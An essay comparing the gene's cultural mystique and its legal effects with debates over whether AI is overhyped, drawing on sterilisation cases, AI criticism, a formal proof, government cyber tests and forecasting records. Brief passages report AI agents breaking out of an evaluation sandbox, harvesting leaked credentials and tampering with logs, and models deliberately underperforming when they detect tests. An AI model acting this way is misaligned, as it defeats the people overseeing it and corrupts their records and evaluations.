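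The ceremony also shows that people can use sacred imagery for the gene without believing that genes determine character, though Nelkin and Lindee tended to treat the two as one. Clinton said that scientists were learning "the language in which God created life", and Collins called the genome "the human book of life". The speakers oversold the genome as a near-miraculous source of cures, but Venter told the same audience that people are "much, much more than the sum total of our genes" and that race has no genetic basis. He also cited a poll that morning in which 46 per cent of Americans expected the project's impact to be negative, which suggests that a large part of the public could hear the promises and be frightened by them.

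### Compulsory sterilisation

Of all American laws, those on sterilisation probably depended most on the gene's image being true. Indiana passed the first in 1907. Virginia followed in 1924 with an act whose preamble asserted that heredity plays an important part in passing on imbecility, epilepsy and crime. The superintendent of a state institution chose Carrie Buck, a young unmarried mother whose own mother lived there, to test the act in court. A witness testified that there was something not quite normal in the look of Buck's baby, Vivian, the third generation of the family.

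In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation act by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough." Carrie Buck's lawyer, a former director of the institution that sought to sterilise her, had barely contested the evidence. Her daughter Vivian later made her school's honour roll and died at eight.

Even the genetics of the time did not support the policy. Eugenicists commonly described feeblemindedness as a recessive trait, which appears only in people who inherit two copies of a gene. If one person in a hundred has such a trait, one in ten copies of the gene in the population is the harmful version, and nine-tenths of those harmful copies are in healthy carriers, whom sterilisation laws would not cover. If nobody with the trait has children, a harmful version that starts at frequency *q* falls to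 *q*/(1 + *nq*) after *n* generations. Cutting the trait from one person in a hundred to one in a thousand would therefore take about 22 generations, or more than 500 years. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, ten years before Holmes wrote.

Officials also wanted to discharge inmates and save money, and they disapproved of unmarried mothers. Some later programmes sterilised women on the ground that they would bring up children badly, which requires no theory of heredity. But the Virginia act as written makes little sense unless bad character is inherited. American doctors eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws of this type. When the Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's law on habitual criminals in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), it attacked the idea of inherited character. Oklahoma sterilised repeat thieves but exempted embezzlers,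 and the court saw no basis for thinking that a tendency to steal was inherited and a tendency to embezzle was not.

### Asilomar

The rules on recombinant DNA had a different origin. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried about putting genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into guidelines for the research it funded.

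The gene's image explains little of this, because the participants feared an infection and the organisers deliberately left the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. The participants did regulate a hazard that nobody had observed, and some hoped that regulating themselves would keep Congress from doing it. The image mattered more afterwards, when the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned of monsters from Harvard's laboratories and the city imposed a moratorium. Congress considered several bills but passed none. As experiments failed to produce the feared organisms, the National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules from 1978 onwards. Sterilisation laws were not tied to evidence in this way, and many stayed in force for decades after geneticists had abandoned the ideas behind them.

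### The 2008 Act

Protection against genetic discrimination was on the genome project's agenda from the start. *The New Precision Stewards?* (Meagher, Watson and colleagues, 2022) traces the project's ethics programme to a 1988 press conference at which James Watson announced money for research to help counter the legacy of eugenics. At the 2000 ceremony, Clinton and Venter both warned of discrimination, and Venter called for new laws, arguing that without them patients would not get the full medical benefit of the genome.

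Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008, by 95 votes to none in the Senate and 414 to one in the House. It bars health insurers from using genetic information, including family medical history, to refuse cover or set premiums. Employers with 15 or more workers may not use it in hiring, firing or promotion, and in most circumstances may not ask for it. The act does not apply to life, disability and long-term-care insurance, smaller employers or the armed forces. It also protects people only against discrimination based on predicted disease, so someone who has already developed a disease must rely on other laws.

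Documented cases of discrimination were few. In the best-known case, a railway company secretly tested workers with wrist injuries for a supposed genetic weakness and settled with the government in 2002 for $2.2 million. Congress acted mainly on the fear that people would avoid tests and research, and the findings it wrote into the act cite the old sterilisation laws. The gene's image therefore shaped this law indirectly, since supporters only had to believe that an employer or insurer might think genes are destiny, even if they did not think so themselves. They also had a sound scientific reason for concern, because an insurer can learn a great deal from a test for Huntington's disease. The act's omissions, which include life insurance, look more like the result of bargaining, because a life insurer could misuse the same test result just as easily.

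### Myriad and the judges

Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which certain mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and used them to stop other American laboratories from offering the test. Doctors, patients and researchers sued. Their supporters asked how a company could own part of a person's body, a question that gets much of its force from the idea that genes are the self. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiffs on most points but used hardly any of this language. It applied an old rule about natural substances and held that a DNA segment is a product of nature, which nobody can patent merely by isolating it. It also held that a company can patent a synthetic version that does not occur naturally. The image of the gene as the self helped bring the case to public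 attention, but patent doctrine and the price of a test are enough to explain the result.

One would most expect genetic determinism to sway courts in criminal sentencing, and an experiment has tested whether it does. In 2012 the psychologist Lisa Aspinwall and two colleagues at the University of Utah gave 181 state trial judges the same invented case of a brutal assault by a man diagnosed as a psychopath. Half the judges also read expert testimony that a gene variant and abnormal brain development had contributed to his condition. Those judges gave an average sentence of 12.83 years, against 13.93 for the others, and 47.8 per cent of them listed at least one mitigating factor, against 29.7 per cent of the others.

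Biological evidence shifted responsibility, as Nelkin and Lindee expected, but it took only about a year off a long sentence. Most judges in both groups still listed aggravating factors, and some thought that an incurable cause made the man more dangerous. The two California lawyers had disagreed along the same lines. The testimony covered both genes and the brain, so the experiment cannot show that DNA has a special influence on judges. It does show that a court can reduce a sentence because of a "gene for" story, whether or not later research supports it.

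### Should genes have their own law?

The 2008 act rests on genetic exceptionalism, the view that genetic information raises special problems and needs special rules. Defenders of this view point out that DNA lasts for life, that it reveals things about relatives who never agreed to a test, and that genetic information has a history of abuse. *A decade of research on genetic privacy* (Slobogin, Tellis and colleagues, 2025) adds, from a survey of privacy experts, that genome data stay sensitive indefinitely, so encryption that is safe today may not protect them long enough.

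However, other kinds of information share most of these features. A positive HIV test can also damage a person's prospects and reveal something about a partner. The act stops employers from asking for a polygenic score, but no comparable federal law covers a mother's education, which predicts schooling slightly better. Two people with the same risk of a heart attack can have different rights because one person's risk comes from a gene and the other's from a bad diet. Rules like these may also reinforce the belief that DNA is uniquely revealing.

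Slobogin and colleagues found that the American public does not strongly endorse genetic exceptionalism. People may worry no more about genetic privacy than about financial privacy, and their concern depends on who wants the information and why. They also concluded that experts often overstate the risk of someone identifying people from anonymous genetic data, although members of ethnic and sexual minorities were more anxious about disclosure than others. If lawmakers treated genes separately because of a mystique, they may have overestimated how strongly the public felt it.

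The determinist image of the gene produced determinist law in only some of these cases. It led to sterilisation laws, and the memory of sterilisation then helped to produce a law that restrains employers and insurers. People who believe that a gene has great power may want to use that power or to keep others from using it, and the second group won the only near-unanimous vote in Congress among these cases. A protective law can therefore owe as much to an exaggerated image as a cruel law does, and it may still be worth having.

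## The case that AI has been made into a myth of the same kind

Critics who call AI a myth describe a process much like the one Nelkin and Lindee described for the gene. Researchers who needed money described their work in flattering terms borrowed from other fields, journalists repeated those terms, and the public came to picture the machines as thinking, which their actual abilities did not justify. Companies and officials then used that picture in arguments about money, blame and law. Each critic explains a different part of this process, and none was writing about the gene.

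### Where the thinking machine came from

Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, trace the idea to the 1950s. They looked for it in articles from 1950 to 1975 in two magazines read by scientists and engineers, *Scientific American* and the British *New Scientist*. From about 1,240 articles in the first and 600 in the second, they chose roughly 100 from each for close reading.

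They use "myth" in the sense of the media scholar Vincent Mosco, who wrote that myths "are not true or false, but living or dead", and they conclude that a historian should explain accurate and mistaken beliefs about a technology in the same way. A myth in this sense could come true, so their claim is weaker than the word suggests.

They found that contributors described computers in words taken from biology and psychology. In 1950 W. Grey Walter suggested that the engineers of the great computing machines had unknowingly copied their own brains. In 1971 *New Scientist* printed the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" over a report about a robot with a sense of touch. Contributors also answered doubts about the present with promises about the future. In 1960 one writer hoped that AI might help to cure cancer, because cancer could be defined as "misinformation or an error in a feedback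 system". Other forecasts were more sensible. In 1964 a contributor expected computers to control traffic in busy city centres within twenty years, and many cities did have computer-controlled traffic lights by then.

Sceptics wrote for the same magazines. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a brain built from vacuum tubes would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such disputes helped the myth survive by keeping it in public view, much as quarrels between believers and doubters sustain parapsychology. If they are right, today's critics of AI are also helping the myth survive. But the argument is hard to refute, because it treats both praise and criticism as evidence that the myth persists.

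C. Dianne Martin had earlier blamed journalists for the image of the computer as a giant brain and thought computer scientists had tried to correct it. Natale and Ballatore found that leading researchers promoted the image themselves, as the leaders of the genome project did with the gene. But their evidence has the same weakness as Nelkin and Lindee's. They call their method content analysis but do not report how often each theme appeared, and their sources, magazines for engineers, are not evidence of what everyone else believed.

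The name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Bender (2026), a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that it was a marketing term from the start. In Bender's account, the name tied together unrelated problems, appealed to the funder and kept the group apart from cybernetics, the neighbouring field led by Norbert Wiener. The applicants presented the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence as a "conjecture", which spared them from defending it.

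This is good evidence of motive, because the applicants, like James Watson before Congress, were addressing a known funder. It is weaker evidence that the name persuaded the funder. They asked for only $13,500, and one of them was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, whose reputation may have counted for more than the name.

Bender also explains how a belief in thinking machines could take hold. Jon Turney had found this kind of explanation missing from Nelkin and Lindee's account of the gene. To understand a sentence, people work out what its writer must have meant, so they imagine a mind behind the words by reflex, even when a program produced them. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. He expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing, but his secretary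 asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Bender thinks modern chatbots exploit the same reflex, and that sellers use the shared label "AI" to lend a chatbot's credibility to unrelated products. Unlike genes, though, chatbots can hold a conversation. If users get the impression of a mind directly from that conversation, scientists' sales talk may matter less to AI's image than it did to the gene's.

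### Words with two meanings

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine the vocabulary of AI in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. They call it strategic when a speaker benefits from both a familiar human meaning that impresses the public and a narrow technical meaning to fall back on when someone objects. Their name for this practice is "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting".

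"Reasoning" is one of their examples. In 2022 researchers at Google found that a language model gave better answers when it first wrote out intermediate steps. They left open in the text whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but they called the paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Unlike Watson, whose critics dropped the qualification from his line about fate and genes, the researchers left out their own.

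"Agent" works in a similar way. In computer science, an agent can be any program that turns inputs into actions, often in a loop. Google tells customers that its agents "show reasoning, planning, and memory", which sounds like an employee. If an agent causes harm, the company can return to the technical meaning, in which an agent is a program and bears no responsibility.

LaCroix and colleagues call the practice strategic because its effects are foreseeable and because investors, journals and newspapers reward it. They do not claim that anyone intends to deceive, which makes the charge easier to sustain but a weaker claim about motive than the word "strategic" implies. The equivalent in genetics is "heritability". Judge Parslow confused its statistical and everyday meanings, though no one had planned the confusion.

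LaCroix and colleagues recommend plain technical terms as a remedy. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in the 1970s that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He advised them to use a meaningless label such as G0034 and see whether they could convince anyone that the part understood something. This is a good discipline, but sometimes a program passes that test. If tests show that a system reliably works through new problems step by step, "reasoning" may be the shortest accurate word for what it does.

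President Donald Trump has proposed a change of vocabulary in the opposite direction, because he thought the name "artificial intelligence" did not flatter the technology enough. Firstpost's *'It's pure genius': Trump wants to rename 'artificial intelligence' because* (2025) reported his complaint about the word "artificial": "It's not artificial, it's genius, pure genius." *Trump says he's renaming AI to 'super intelligence'* (Jira, 2026) reported that he told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that all United States documents would switch to "super intelligence", which he called much more accurate. McCarthy had picked the original name 71 years earlier to interest a foundation.

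The new name was already in use for hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out. A government document about "super intelligence" could therefore concern a customer-service chatbot or a machine that nobody has built. This is an unusual case of polysemy, because the specialists' meaning is the grander one.

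Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, treats the proposal as the latest in a long line of bad metaphors that mislead the public and "derail legal and policy frameworks". Another of these metaphors is "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements. Sinha objects that a language model predicts a plausible sequence of words in the same way whether its answer is true or false, whereas "hallucination" implies that it normally perceives the truth and has briefly lost touch with it.

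Sinha is right about the operation, but a misleading word need not push policy in a particular direction. In the same speech, Trump rejected international supervision of AI and compared warnings about the technology to those about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). People who fear superintelligence use the same word when they call for strict controls. The idea of the gene also lent itself to different conclusions when California's Supreme Court considered the two lawyers who drank.

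### Accuracy without explanation

In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) give the most developed theory of why people are in awe of AI. They studied talk about deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks on large amounts of data. They call this talk "enchanted" because it presents the systems as magical and beyond present scientific understanding, and "determinism" because it also presents them as reliable detectors of patterns, including patterns that reveal a person's identity, emotions or character.

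They start from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that modern people had stopped believing in mysterious forces because they assumed that calculation could, in principle, master everything. Deep learning fits this badly because it consists of calculation, yet experts cannot fully explain why it works so well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called deep learning "still a kind of magic".

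Campolo and Crawford argue that admirers then treat this gap in knowledge as a sign of superhuman insight. A high accuracy score takes the place of an explanation, so people stop asking how the system reached its answer or whether anyone should have posed the question. If the system does harm, its makers can ask "how could we have known?" Campolo and Crawford say that enchantment takes hold when systems succeed, at least by their makers' own measures, so it does not require anyone to exaggerate.

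Campolo and Crawford use the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished experts, and a *Wired* reporter wrote that machines were now capable of "moments of genius". Campolo and Crawford reply that the program was doing mathematical optimisation after training on a huge collection of past games. Their account omits that AlphaGo had also improved by playing against itself, and calling the process optimisation does not make the move any less good.

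Another of their examples is closer to the case of the gene. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University collected photographs of white users from an American dating site. A neural network converted each face into 4,096 numbers, and a simpler statistical model used them to predict whether the person was gay. It scored 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than people can see. They added that the result was consistent with a theory that hormones before birth influence orientation.

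Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy score was used in place of a causal explanation. A model might get such scores from grooming, glasses or the angle of the camera, none of which has anything to do with hormones in the womb. The score also sounds more impressive than it is, because it measures how often the model could pick out the gay man from a pair of men, one gay and one straight. Among 1,000 men, 50 of them gay, even a model that correctly classified 81 per cent of gay men and 81 per cent of straight men would label about 40 gay men and 180 straight men as gay, so more than four-fifths of the men it labelled gay would be straight.

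Bender gives an example of officials handing over responsibility outright. In September 2025 the prime minister of Albania, Edi Rama, announced that, to prevent corruption, a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public contracts. Bender argues that if such decisions follow fixed rules, an ordinary program could make them, and if they need judgement, elected officials who leave them to a chatbot are avoiding the work voters gave them.

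### A single future

In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) studied 31 English-language texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They chose widely reported or cited texts that covered different positions. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by "catastrophists" who feared disaster, and five by critics of both camps; the other three presented several views. They identified recurring themes, compared the technical claims with AI research, and then considered the political effects. They grouped their findings under four headings.

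- **Human nature.** Commentators treat human and machine intelligence as comparable, and they write as if AI affects "humanity" equally. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that AI models have memory, personality and creativity. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues object that talk of humanity hides the workers and minorities who are most exposed to harm.
- **Agency.** Commentators describe AI as slipping out of human control and regulation as a way to regain it. Few of them dwell on the responsibility of the people who chose to build it.
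- **Economics.** Enthusiasts want free competition. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that big AI companies should be allowed to build "as fast and aggressively as they can". Catastrophists want regulation, but mainly against the most extreme dangers.
- **Time.** Events are accelerating towards one outcome, so everyone must act at once. Even the critics wrote that "it is indeed time to act", though against the companies' present conduct.

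Garibay-Petersen and colleagues conclude that AI is becoming "more than what its 'technical' specifications would warrant", in a way that leaves less room for democratic choice. Parliaments and voters are slow, and a sense of emergency favours whoever seems ready to respond, often AI companies. This is why some critics say that talk of danger serves the industry.

Part of this conclusion was almost unavoidable given the sample. Twenty-three of the 31 texts came from people the researchers had classed as strong enthusiasts or strong pessimists, so strong claims were to be expected. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also don't report how many texts expressed each theme, and they did not study readers.

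### Gene and AI side by side

| Feature | The gene | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Religious language | Geneticists called the genome the Bible and the Holy Grail | Commentators promise salvation or ruin, and researchers speak of magic |
| Metaphors used to raise funds | Walter Gilbert held up a compact disc and said "This is you" | McCarthy's group offered a foundation "artificial intelligence", and companies now sell "agents" |
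| Essence | A person's true self is equivalent to their genes | Intelligence is one quality, which brains have and machines can have more of |
| Destiny | Genes fix what a person becomes | Technical progress fixes what society becomes |
| Blame passed to the object | An offender, or the state, blames DNA | A company or an official blames the system |

People certainly use religious language about AI. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* looks particularly at how closely talk of greater-than-human intelligence resembles religious talk. It quotes a writer who traced transhumanism, the hope of overcoming human limits through technology, to Isaiah's promise that anyone who dies at a hundred will seem a mere youth.

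But some of the magical talk that Campolo and Crawford collected was meant as criticism, unlike the geneticists' talk of the Holy Grail. Ali Rahimi of Google called machine learning "alchemy" to complain that colleagues did not understand their own methods, and François Chollet, also of Google, mocked its "folklore and magic spells".

The histories of the gene and AI meet in the idea of essence. Bender traces the idea of intelligence as a single number to race science, and eugenicists relied on much the same idea when they sterilised people as "feebleminded". That history is a good reason to be careful with the word "intelligence", but not to dismiss every test of a machine's abilities, since a field can be sound despite its origins, as chemistry is despite its roots in alchemy. The harms also differ, because a false belief about Carrie Buck's genes harmed Buck herself, while a false belief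 about a chatbot's intelligence mostly harms the people who rely on it.

The most important difference is that people used the gene to explain human behavior, while they describe AI as doing things itself. Sinha's article illustrates this unintentionally. Sinha objects to phrases such as "sandbox breakout" for an incident in which AI agents left a sealed test environment during an evaluation and reached the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Yet Sinha's plainer account still describes the agents bypassing barriers, harvesting leaked credentials and tampering with logs. The intrusion still needs explaining without the metaphors, whereas Border and colleagues found no clear effect of the "depression genes" when they tested them in large samples.

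In the face study, people used AI to say what someone is, as they had used the gene. In most other cases, the nearest counterpart to genetic determinism is technological determinism, the belief that a technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. Genetic determinism discourages governments from trying to help people through social services, just as technological determinism discourages them from trying to steer a technology.

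However, believing in technological determinism can help make it true, whereas believing in a gene for crime cannot create one. Natale and Ballatore mention Moore's law, the 1965 forecast of steady growth in the number of components on a chip, which the industry came to treat as a target. Similarly, investors who believe that powerful AI is inevitable may fund it and so bring it about.

Not all the catastrophists are determinists, though Garibay-Petersen and colleagues suggest they are. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, one of the texts those researchers discuss, asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, so they must have thought that people could stop.

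AI also differs from genes in who can be blamed. A genetic excuse relieves the person who acted, and nobody manufactured that person's genes. But a company built the AI system, and usually another organisation chose to use it, so a court has someone to hold liable. Sometimes a junior employee gets the blame instead. Bender cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who compared the safety driver in a self-driving car to a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs the blame and protects the manufacturer.

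### When the critics' examples go out of date

Anyone who says AI's abilities are exaggerated has to say what AI can really do, and some of these critics' answers are now out of date. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues cited research by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen to show that GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, had not passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Jones and Bergen tested a newer model, GPT-4.5, and told it to adopt a human persona. Judges who talked to the model and a person at the same time picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time.

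Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also wrote, in an article published in 2025, that current models struggled with problems unlike those already solved. That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the newly written problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Slow academic publishing partly explains the discrepancy, since much of the article's technical evidence concerned GPT-4.

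Bender's claim that the things sold as AI "are all separate systems" has a similar problem. It is true of programs that predict protein shapes or play Go, but her list also includes translation, transcription and text generation, and by January 2026 a single commercial model could do all three.

These errors most weaken the claim that AI's image exceeds the science, because that claim depends on what the science shows at the time. They weaken the arguments about responsibility much less. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli, who observed that a woman rejected by a sexist hiring system is subject to the power of the people who wrote it and the people who chose to use it. That would be true even if the system were excellent at everything else. Campolo and Crawford's theory might even apply better to more capable systems, since a more impressive score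 makes it easier to stop asking for an explanation.

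## The case that AI's abilities can be checked directly

Many claims about AI are about performance, which people can test. If a company says that its model can translate a contract, a customer can give it a contract and have a translator read the result. A claim that a gene makes people violent is harder to check because it is about a cause that nobody can see. Someone could watch a violent man for years without finding out whether the claim is true, since he would behave the same way if his childhood were to blame. People who defend AI against the charge of mystique conclude that its image can't become as inaccurate as the gene's did, because so many people can test what AI does.

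The argument works for claims about what a system can do, but less well for claims about what it is. People who typed to ELIZA in the 1960s observed it directly, and some still came away thinking it understood them.

### Two claims side by side

Researchers once claimed that a serotonin gene raised the risk of depression. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology (the study of shapes). An outsider would have to check these two claims in very different ways.

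The conjecture concerns two senses in which spaces can be the same. It takes two coordinates to specify a position on the surface of an ordinary ball, and four to specify one on the "four-sphere". Two spaces are topologically the same if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches them point for point. Being smoothly the same is stricter, because the map and its inverse must also have derivatives everywhere. The map *y* = *x*³ matches the number line with itself continuously in both directions, but its inverse, the cube root, has no finite derivative at zero. The number line is still smoothly the same as itself, because another map, *y* = *x*, meets the stricter condition. The conjecture held that every smooth space topologically the same as the four-sphere is also smoothly the same. To refute it, a mathematician needs to find one such space for which no map to the four-sphere meets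 the stricter condition.

OpenAI published six papers on such "exotic" spheres, along with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

| What an outsider must do | "This gene raises the risk of depression" | "The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false" |
|---|---|---|
| Pin down the claim | Choose a definition of depression before looking at the data | Confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches the conjecture |
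| Get the material | Obtain DNA and health records from tens of thousands of people | Download the published files |
| Look for hidden weaknesses | Allow for chance, ancestry and the number of genes tried | Check that the proof adds no assumptions and skips no steps |
| Run the test | Compare people who have different versions of the gene | Have Lean check the proof |
| Interpret the result | Weigh an estimate that applies to groups and has a margin of error | See whether Lean accepted the proof |

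Checking the proof took about a day, whereas researchers took more than two decades to discredit the depression genes. Lean accepted the central theorem with only its standard axioms and no gaps, according to a public build report that was available by 5 December and is described in GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). An unconnected website, Go Check Yourself, started on the same steps that day. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) describes how the site saved an exact copy of the files, compared the formal statement with the conjecture and scanned the code for hidden assumptions before compiling anything.

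Anyone with a suitable computer can run Lean, but a mathematician has to compare the statements, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be useless. This check takes little work because the mathematician doesn't have to follow the whole proof. The reviewers who passed the depression papers had no comparable check.

Lean checked only part of what OpenAI published. The formal proof establishes that one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many, and mathematicians have to check those arguments by reading them. The papers give a second argument for the main result, using "lasagna modules", which the mathematician Kim Morrison had defined with two colleagues. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked about how mathematicians now work, noting that nobody had yet put this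 second argument into Lean, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison then posted a plan for the missing Lean proof and invited readers to have their own AI systems work on it.

### Daily use and official tests

Few claims about AI come with a proof that a computer can check. Most people's evidence is their own use of it. More than a billion people use AI. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026 in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter used them every day. Readers of the magazines Nelkin and Lindee studied had never used a gene the way people use a chatbot. They learned about genes from scientists, journalists and scriptwriters, so they had no experience of their own to compare with what they were told.

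Daily use, however, shows only some of what a model can do. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes learns whether it is good at recipes, but not whether it could break into a company's network. A few organisations test such abilities for everyone else. The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to evaluate the most advanced models, often before their release.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of its hardest test so far, a simulated attack on the network of a fictional company. AISI had not planted any way into the network. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every run they completed, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. No model had beaten even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026.

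Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in just over five hours. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that nobody had expected a solution until the following year.

The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the fictional company had no security staff defending it. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping attackers, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The institute nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because both models carried out original security research, which it had not seen before.

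Most tests of this kind do set a floor on a model's abilities. Success in a properly run test shows that the ability exists, but a model may fail because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. It may even have done worse on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", meaning that a model recognises a test and holds back. In candidate-gene research, the positive results were suspect because many came from chance, but chance is a poor explanation when a model gets into a hardened network every time.

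### What forecasters expected

If AI's reputation exceeded its abilities, people should have expected more from it than it delivered. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared expectations with results over 18 months. He found that the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that the things they promised within six months mostly arrived in six to 18 months.

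| Measure | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, by the time a skilled person needs | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
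| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both FrontierMath and the programming test. AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the standing of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

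On these measures, AI was more capable than its image suggested, while the opposite was true of the gene. Someone who heavily discounted the genome project's medical promises would have been about right, but would have been badly wrong to discount AI companies' promises just as heavily between early 2025 and late 2026.

Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype, so the review vindicates him. But most of the outcomes are public numbers that anyone can look up, and two of the largest misses it lists are his own.

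The choice of forecasts matters more. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five that had come due by August 2026, only one was correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Prominent predictions are likely to be bold, and several of these were about AI's effect on work, which can lag well behind its abilities. Even Todd found no large effect on employment or national income, and he and most other forecasters had not expected one so soon.

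The most dramatic scenario, *AI 2027*, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Published in 2025, it has AI going from automating all programming to superintelligence within about a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found that measurable progress had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75. So the people who did most to create AI's public image overestimated its progress somewhat, but by less than the public underestimated it.

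Todd's review is good evidence against the charge that people expect too much of AI in tests, but it doesn't show what image they have of AI, including whether they think it has a mind. Most people have probably never heard of FrontierMath, and someone who guesses far too low when asked about next year's score might still believe that the chatbot on his phone has feelings.

### Errors that one user cannot see

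Users cannot tell from a chatbot's answer how often it makes mistakes, and this caused practical trouble before the American midterm elections of November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, described a study of seven chatbots commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The nonprofit's founder gave the full figures in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

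Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong and its errors are independent. A voter who asks five questions has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of getting five correct answers, and would then reasonably conclude that the chatbot is reliable. A voter who gets a wrong deadline may conclude the same, because a wrong date looks like a right one.

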